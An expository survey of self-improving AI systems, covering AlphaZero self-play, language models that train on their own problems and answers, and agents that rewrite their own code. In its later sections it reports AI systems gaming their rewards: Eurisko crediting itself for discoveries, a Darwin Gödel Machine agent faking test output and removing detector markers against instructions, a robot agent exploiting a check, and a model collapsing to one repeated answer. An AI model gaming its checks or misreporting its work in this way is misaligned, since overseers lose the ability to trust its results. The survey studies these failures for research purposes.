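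AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it played like a beginner, often capturing stones greedily. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) against the older program's 48. Each batch of self-play was 25,000 games, which took about 22 minutes at the run's average rate.

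To measure how much human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on them. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and had won 60–0 online against top professionals. This second comparison isolates the effect of human games less well, because Master also used hand-designed board features.

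AlphaZero's results appeared in a preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and a year later in fuller form, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The later paper gives these times:

| Game | Program to beat | Time to overtake it | Full training run |
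|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on fast search and years of human tuning. In the preprint's chess match, each side had one minute per move. The later match against Stockfish was a better test, with 1,000 games in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. It won 91% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

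The short training times in the table depended on DeepMind using 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the work of the four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish. The full chess run included 44 million games, or about 1,360 per second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. So although training took only hours, AlphaZero learned very slowly per game. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, lists the slow learning of self-play systems among the field's open problems.

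### Why self-play worked

The rules of Go are exact, and a computer can apply them with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or a quarter of a millisecond each, including the network's evaluation. If a game lasts 200 moves, the three-day run contained about 1.6 trillion simulations. Blunders in them did no harm. Nobody could collect experience that fast by running a company or treating patients.

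Games also have a definite winner, although ensuring this in Go required suitable scoring rules. Human scoring doesn't always work if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, and a program that moves at random will often stop too early. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final board.

Finally, a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better. The result of an even game provides one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time provides about 0.08 bits. Self-play keeps the games even from the first random moves to superhuman level. The search also provides a training target for every move, so the program gets much more information from each game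 than natural selection gets from an animal's life.

Researchers still use AlphaZero's method where these conditions hold. *WallZero* (2026) describes a program for the board game WallGo. They also use AlphaZero-style programs to check whether games are balanced.

DeepMind's MuZero relaxed the first condition by searching with a learned model instead of the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The model takes an internal summary of the position and a possible move, and predicts the next summary, the reward, the value and the likely moves. The summary doesn't have to describe the board, as long as it leads to good predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no built-in rules to search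 with.

MuZero still depended on some of the original conditions. The real game supplied the results and the legal moves at the start of each search, and MuZero could play it any number of times. A version built to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, equivalent to 39 days of non-stop play. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains in Atari levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Their method did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

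### Why strength at Go stayed there

AlphaZero is a general learning algorithm, but each trained network plays only one game. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each starting from random weights. A chess network has 4,672 possible outputs, each standing for a chess move, so it cannot output a Go move. DeepMind acknowledged in *AlphaZero*, its 2018 announcement of the results, that highly skilled AI systems often failed at slightly modified tasks.

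A shared format for the moves would not have made AlphaZero's abilities more general. Millions of games of Go contain no information about French grammar or tax law. The self-play loop also rewarded only winning, so it did not train the network in any other ability.

Self-play can leave gaps even within Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman program that learns in the AlphaZero style. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by luring KataGo into letting a large ring of its own stones get captured, a method human experts have learned to use without a computer. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports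 that a new attacker still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Self-play prepares a program for opponents like itself, and a strong Go program would not normally play this way.

In smaller games, researchers can measure what self-play misses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-style program with perfect solvers. In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 79% of the time but made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. In Chomp, where players take turns removing blocks from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner, it chose a best move only 47% of the time on a 10 × 11 board. Adding the solver's answers to the training raised that to 100%, so the network could learn those moves, and the weak point was the training signal from self-play. A wrong forecast by the network causes errors in the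 search, which then gives the network a wrong training target.

### The learning algorithm never changed

AlphaGo Zero got better at part of the work of improving itself. The network learned from the results of its own search, and a stronger network made the search stronger, so later versions learned from better examples. But the loss function, the network's architecture and the rule for updating the weights stayed the same throughout each run. The gains also eventually shrank. The 40-day run took about 21 days to reach AlphaGo Master's level, and the remaining 19 days added only about 330 Elo points.

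In one small exception, a network produced by the loop helped to adjust the next one. Before the 40-day run, DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings automatically. This was a one-time adjustment set up by engineers, and AlphaZero later reused the same settings for all three games.

AlphaGo Zero also used a little selection between versions of its network. A new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated one network. It still beat AlphaGo Zero, which shows that a loop driven by learning could improve without selecting among its own versions. The match doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the test, because AlphaZero's training batches were also twice as large.

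The larger improvements to the method came from people, and a Go program could not have found them by playing more Go. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate networks for choosing moves and predicting the winner added about 600 more. KataGo's developer later trained the network to predict extra things, such as who would own each point on the board, and changed its architecture and training in other ways. According to Wang and colleagues, these changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than an earlier open program of the same kind.

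## Language models that train on their own problems and answers

AlphaZero could produce all of its own training data because the rules of each game determined who had won. English writing has no such rules for quality, so training a language model on its own writing requires another way to tell good work from bad. Since 2022, researchers have used the model for more and more of the training process. At first it wrote only the answers. Later it also wrote the problems, and in the newest experiments it determines how its own weights should change.

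### Training on answers that turned out to be right

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model answered questions from an existing set, writing out its reasoning, and a program kept the attempts whose final answer matched the answer key. The model trained on these attempts and tried again. When it got a question wrong, it was given the correct answer and wrote reasoning that led to it, so hard questions also produced training data. On a test of everyday common sense, a model with 6 billion weights rose from 37% to 72.5%, about level with a GPT-3 thirty times its size. The filter was crude because it checked only final answers. A random guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, so STaR also trained on the reasoning behind lucky guesses.

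Two methods from 2024 tried to train models without an answer key. In SPIN, a model learned to tell human-written responses from those of its own previous version, and to write more like the humans. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improvement, points out that the human examples limit how good a SPIN model can get. Yuan and colleagues at Meta built self-rewarding language models, which graded their own responses and trained to prefer those with high grades. Between the first and third rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10% to 20%. But the responses also more than doubled in length, and the benchmark's judge was a language model with a known bias towards long answers. Huxiu reports that the grades drifted upwards in a follow-up where the model also graded its own grading.

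The Chinese company DeepSeek returned to training with known answers and got a much larger effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. People supplied the problems but no examples of how to reason about them. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and fixed rules were used to check them, either by comparing final answers with the known ones or by running code against tests. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because the model might have learned to fool it.

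Training then scored each solution relative to the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, with r = 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to A. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

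The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and change approach, although the training did not directly reward any of this. The run took 198 hours on 512 chips. The model was awkward to use because it switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning, and DeepSeek added further training stages to make R1, the model it released for general use.

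A fixed set of problems becomes less useful in this kind of training as the model improves. The model learns nothing more from problems it solves on every attempt, so someone has to keep writing harder ones.

### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training problems. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner plays two roles with the same weights. As proposer it writes small Python programs, and as solver it answers questions about them. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The researchers supplied only one program, which returns whatever it receives.

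In a hypothetical case, the proposer writes this program and chooses the input [3, 4, 5, 7]:

```
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total = 2 * total + n
        else:
            total = total - 1
    return total
```

1. A computer runs the program twice and gets 25 both times. It would reject a program that crashed, called a forbidden package or gave a different output on the second run.
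2. The solver sees the program and the input, but not the output, and makes eight attempts. Two of them give 25. Some of the others skip the step for even numbers and give 29.
3. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and each wrong one −0.5. An answer in the wrong format would earn −1.
4. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s, which is 2/8 here. The reward is 1 − s, or 0.75. If s is 0 or 1, the proposer gets nothing, because a problem that is impossible or trivial for the solver teaches it nothing.
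5. Training adjusts the shared weights using both sets of rewards.

The model can set itself problems that it would usually get wrong, because writing a program is easier than working out what the program does. Running it then gives the correct answer and takes very little compute.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on six pretrained models, including the five below. The coding score is an average over three tests, and the mathematics score is an average over six. The last column is the average of those two scores.

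| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Mathematics improved more than coding in all five, although the models practised only on code. Some of that gain probably came from recovering abilities the models already had. The 14B coding model started out worse at mathematics than the 7B one, which suggests that it had abilities it wasn't using. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 overall, almost the same as self-play achieved from the same base. The individual tests are also small, so a rise from 6.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME means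 two more problems solved out of 30.

Zhao and colleagues stress that their best 7B model beat the next-best comparable model, which had trained on human-written problems, by 1.8 points. But their model started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the runner-up started from the plain version. When both methods started from the plain version, training on 57,000 human-chosen problems gave a score of 48.6 and self-play gave 46.8. Self-play did slightly worse in that comparison, though coming so close without any human problems is still impressive.

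Another of their experiments is relevant to recursion, because a model that gets better at setting problems is improving part of its own training process. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained only the solver, leaving the proposer with whatever skill it picked up indirectly. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so training the proposer accounted for about a fifth of the 7-point gain.

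During a coding exercise, the Llama model wrote that it aimed to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended oversight of such training loops.

### Replacing the computer with a vote

Python can only mark problems about programs. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a model to set itself mathematics problems in ordinary language, where no interpreter can produce the answer. They made two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Solver attempts each of the Challenger's problems ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is

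1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The formula favours a different difficulty from the one in Absolute Zero:

| Share of attempts that count as correct | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero favors problems that the Solver gets right half the time because the rewards within a group of attempts then vary most, which gives the Solver the most to learn from. Absolute Zero instead gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can only just manage. That makes sense when a computer guarantees the answer, but R-Zero takes its answers from a vote, and a problem on which hardly any attempts agree probably has the wrong answer attached.

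The Challenger trains first, against a frozen Solver. It then writes thousands of problems, a filter keeps those of medium difficulty, and the Solver trains on them. After three rounds, *R-Zero* raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues report that the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points in general reasoning.

Majority voting became less accurate as the problems got harder. Graded by GPT-4o, the majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, so by then the Solver was training on wrong answers to more than a third of its problems. Later work from some of the same researchers found that performance in unguided loops like this one soon levels off or declines, and that mixing in a small amount of human-written data helps.

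*Dr. Zero* (2026) instead gets its answers from documents outside the model. A proposer writes questions that take one or more web searches to answer, and a solver learns to find the answers. Both start from the same model, with no human-written questions. Searching can bring in facts the model has never seen, which can't happen when it votes on its own answers.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

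A model can also take over part of the training procedure. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a model writes the text it will train on and sometimes the training settings. They call this output a "self-edit" and compare writing it to how a student rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

SEAL consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit, and trains briefly on that list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers test each self-edit in the inner loop, keep the one that led to the best answers for each passage, and train the model to write more like those.

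The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the test questions came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers against the human answer key.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before outer-loop training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
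| The passage and its own notes, after two outer-loop rounds | 47.0% |

The model learned a good deal from restating the passage in several ways, but almost nothing from reading it once more. After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights wrote slightly better notes for itself than the ones GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, wrote for it.

This is a small case of real recursion, since the improved model did a better job of the next improvement. But the gains shrank quickly, from 4.0 points in the first round to 3.3 in the second and less in later rounds. Changing the prompt raised the score more than the first two rounds combined. The untrained model reached 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways. With that prompt, the first round of training raised the score to 55.3% and the second to 55.6%.

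In a separate test, SEAL was applied to ARC, a collection of visual puzzles in which each task gives a few examples of an unknown rule. A model with a billion weights chose its own learning rate, number of training passes and ways of transforming the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before outer-loop training and 72.5% afterwards. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

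SEAL is slow because every self-edit needs a separate training run of 30 to 45 seconds. A round on the reading task took 750 of these runs, or about six hours on two H100 chips. The ARC training took two to three hours on one chip.

When Zweiger and colleagues taught the model one passage after another, it also began to forget, and its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. Any system that keeps improving has to solve this problem, and in January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT and ETH Zurich reported progress with a method called self-distillation. One copy of the model is given a worked example, which people still have to supply, and acts as the teacher. A second copy attempts the task without the example and learns to match the teacher's predictions on its own attempts. Because the second copy trains on text it would have written anyway, its other abilities change less. It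 learned several skills in turn and kept much more of the earlier ones than a model that copied the examples directly.

### Self-Rewriting: editing the weights by hand

In SEAL, the model chooses its training material, and gradient descent changes the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) removed gradient descent, so any change to the weights had to come from code the model wrote. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. It had access to its own weights through Python, along with its marked answers to practice math problems. In each session, it could run itself up to 20 times, with and without a proposed edit.

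The model's main problem was failing to end its answers. 80.5% of them hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, but 96% of those it finished were correct. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times.

In an early session, the model compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The model then weakened what one layer wrote along that direction by 5%, replacing a weight matrix W with

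W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

Accuracy on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, went from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions under a stricter procedure, in which each edit also had to face a set of reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy on new problems |
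|---|---|---|
| – | None | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3 in 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Changed the last layer along a measured direction | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% |

The gains of 4.0 points from session 2 and 6.6 points from session 8 are solid, but the gain from session 1 could be chance. The gains did not build on each other. Every session started from the original weights, so the 6.6 points come entirely from the session 8 edit. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before. But the procedure compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit it would replace, so a replacement could have lowered accuracy. Only one of the six possible orders of the three edits gives a steady rise.

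The winning edit simply raised a setting that controls how quickly the running memory in those layers fades. Faster fading seems to help the model break out of loops. More answers finished, so more were correct. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics. Developers can also deal with runaway reasoning in other ways, such as cutting it off at a set length.

The repair experiment shows the model's diagnostic skill better. The researchers took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to 0%. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, identified the damaged matrix, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model, and would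 have reached 55.0% if the model had left the other 19 alone. The repair also raised the copy's accuracy over six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, against 84.3% for the undamaged model, although the model had not used images in the session.

The smaller models in the family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, scored zero in all its own tests and eventually withdrew. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to 0%. Each had only one session on its own weights, so the claim that this ability appears in larger models is based on very few trials.

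Each of the eight stricter sessions had a three-hour limit, so together they fit into about a day on a single GPU. People supplied the problems, the answer key and the rules for testing an edit. The obvious next experiment is to let the edited model run the next session on itself, but Fan and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of this section's evidence would mean less if training merely brought out what a model could already do. In 2025 Yue and colleagues, from the Tsinghua University group that also worked on Absolute Zero, argued that this is mostly what happens. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

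1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the pretrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

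Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models with further training solved more problems on the first attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when given enough attempts. Lucky guesses can't fully explain this, because a program that passes a set of tests is hard to write by accident. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

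Within weeks, researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* that most such training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, using about 16,000 GPU hours, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, which the original model had already been trained on heavily, the range of problems the model could solve hardly grew and sometimes shrank.

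Later experiments make the two results look compatible. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up functions on strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then handle combinations of more than two, which it had not practised. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining contained. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for them, but added little when the problems were already easy or when pretraining had left out the basic skills.

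On long tasks, sharpening can also create what are in practice new skills by making old ones reliable. If a task has 30 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a billion attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish about one attempt in five. By Yue's standard, the first model already had the ability, because it would eventually succeed, but nobody would ever have seen it. Sharpening can't supply facts or techniques that the model never encountered in any form. A self-improving system would have to get those from experiments, tools or other data.

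### When a model's own output makes it worse

Training on unfiltered output can also destroy abilities, a failure known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. Quality fell, and by the ninth generation the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

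When each model trains on text that the previous model wrote, rare facts disappear first. Suppose 1 document in 100 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 100 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model has no information about the disease, and neither does any model after it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer facts, which can be lost in the same way.

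The experiment had each generation discard most or all of the human text, which no sensible developer would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens otherwise in a simple case, linear regression. If every generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate instead, the error is at most

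1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however long the process continues. They saw the same contrast in small language models.

A verifier also protects against collapse by bringing in information from outside the model. Using Python to reject wrong predictions makes the training set more accurate than the model that generated it. But a verifier doesn't fully preserve variety. Yue's results suggest that the model may come to rely on one way of solving a problem and lose the others.

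When a model checks its own answers during training, it can learn to hack the reward. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answer to a question matched the one it gave most often. Its accuracy in mathematics at first improved about as much as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers. With further training, the model learned to give the same answer to every question, which was the surest way to earn the reward, and its accuracy collapsed.

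Yet a single round of training on unchecked output can help. Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2026) sampled programs from Qwen3-30B-Instruct, with settings that excluded the most unlikely tokens, and trained the model on them without checking whether any worked. Its score on a set of recent programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The programs contained nothing the model did not already know, so the gain came from sharpening alone. The model learned to avoid unlikely tokens where they do harm, such as in the middle of a line of code. Repeating the process for many rounds would again risk the model losing rare kinds of output.

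### Tasks that a computer can't check

Chen and colleagues rank the possible verifiers by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. In their survey, the demonstrated improvement is stronger when the verifier is more reliable. Self-training works in mathematics and programming and gets worse as answers become harder to check.

Skills that a model practises on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks to some extent. Absolute Zero's models trained on code and improved at mathematics, while R-Zero's trained on mathematics and improved at general reasoning. But the general reasoning tests also have definite answers, and many are multiple choice, so they don't show that the models became better at writing a contract or judging a research proposal.

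The training method affects whether gains in mathematics extend to other areas. Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models with strong mathematics results and found that most had improved little in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other areas, while training it to imitate written solutions often made that performance worse. The likely reason, as with self-distillation, is that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts.

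Developers can also try to build a verifier when none exists. One common method has a second model grade answers using a checklist for each question. An item might be whether a medical answer mentions the dangerous interaction between two drugs. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) found that this worked better on medical questions than asking for a single overall score. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the checklist. Newer systems are meant to remove people from that step too. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops together with the challenger and the solver.

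A judge that learns in the same loop has the same weakness as the self-rewarding models, because nothing in the loop distinguishes better answers from ones the judge overrates. Open-ended skills will probably improve more slowly this way than mathematics and code, and the gains will be harder to confirm. AI research falls between the two, because a computer can measure in hours whether a new training method lowers a small model's loss but can't easily assess whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

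## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can program can edit its own harness. Its language model usually stays fixed, so each attempt takes little compute. People wrote programs that edit themselves long before language models, and one early attempt ran into a problem that researchers still face.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases first. Each rule had a score for how useful it had been. The rules were data that Eurisko could edit, so it could write new ones, including rules for writing rules. In 1981 a fleet that Lenat designed with Eurisko's help won a national tournament for a space-war game.

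Eurisko wrote a rule that quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Lenat was excited by the rule until he worked out what it was doing. Ordinary safeguards didn't work because the rules could edit those too, so Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rules couldn't edit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a much stricter design in 2003. His Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites that code only after proving that the change has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is a formal statement of the machine's purpose. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. If the utility is stated correctly, the proof requirement rules out changes that only look like improvements.

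Such proofs are almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems like an obvious improvement may confuse the agent in a setup it wasn't designed for. Proving that the tool helps would require a theorem about how a network with billions of weights will respond to it on tasks the agent hasn't seen. It is far easier to run the agent with the tool on 60 tasks and count the successes, but this brings back Eurisko's problem, because a program can do well on a test without deserving to.

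### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a simple coding agent, built around a fixed language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
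3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well but have few children. Each agent gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. Its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. With three hypothetical agents, this gives:

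| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

Even C has a chance, which matters because a weak agent can have strong descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The changes were the kind a human engineer would make. The best agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

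The Polyglot result also shows that choosing the best agent inflates its score. During the run, agents were tested on only 50 tasks, and the best one scored 38.0%. The starting agent scored about 14% on both those tasks and the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what they contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
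|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to recursion. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, the gains came early and then tapered off. In that version, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full DGM. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the evidence is thin, because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot. The two versions also modified different agents, and some agents may be easier to improve.

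The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Its developers had found that an agent's own coding score could be a poor guide to its descendants' scores.

One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly in model fees. The DGM could not modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which were protected like the core of Lenat's system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes some later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure that writes their modifications.

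### Faked tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. An agent would write text that looked like the output of a testing tool, then later read that text and treat it as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a task for the DGM. They added hidden markers to the output of real tools, scored agents with a detector that looked for faked tool use, and let the system try to fix the problem. Some changes reduced the faking. But one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change.

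Eurisko did something similar about forty years earlier, when it too could edit something that its score depended on. Preventing a program from editing its test helps, but the program can still exploit a badly designed test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robot whose controlling agent accepted a new skill only after the skill passed several checks. One check used a sphere around an object to test whether the robot had reached it, and the agent learned to stop the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. After 123 rounds of accepted changes, the robot had never completed its actual task.

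### AIDE²: hidden scores and a fixed budget

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, makes both kinds of cheating harder. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has two loops and improves an agent that does AI research.

In the inner loop, the research agent gets some working code and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model. It edits the code, sees a public score, and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It then hands in one solution. AIDE² grades that solution on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's overall grade is

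g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where r₁ to r_T are its private scores on T tasks. The tasks cover training models, designing algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the current best. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't win by spending more. The private data also made a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

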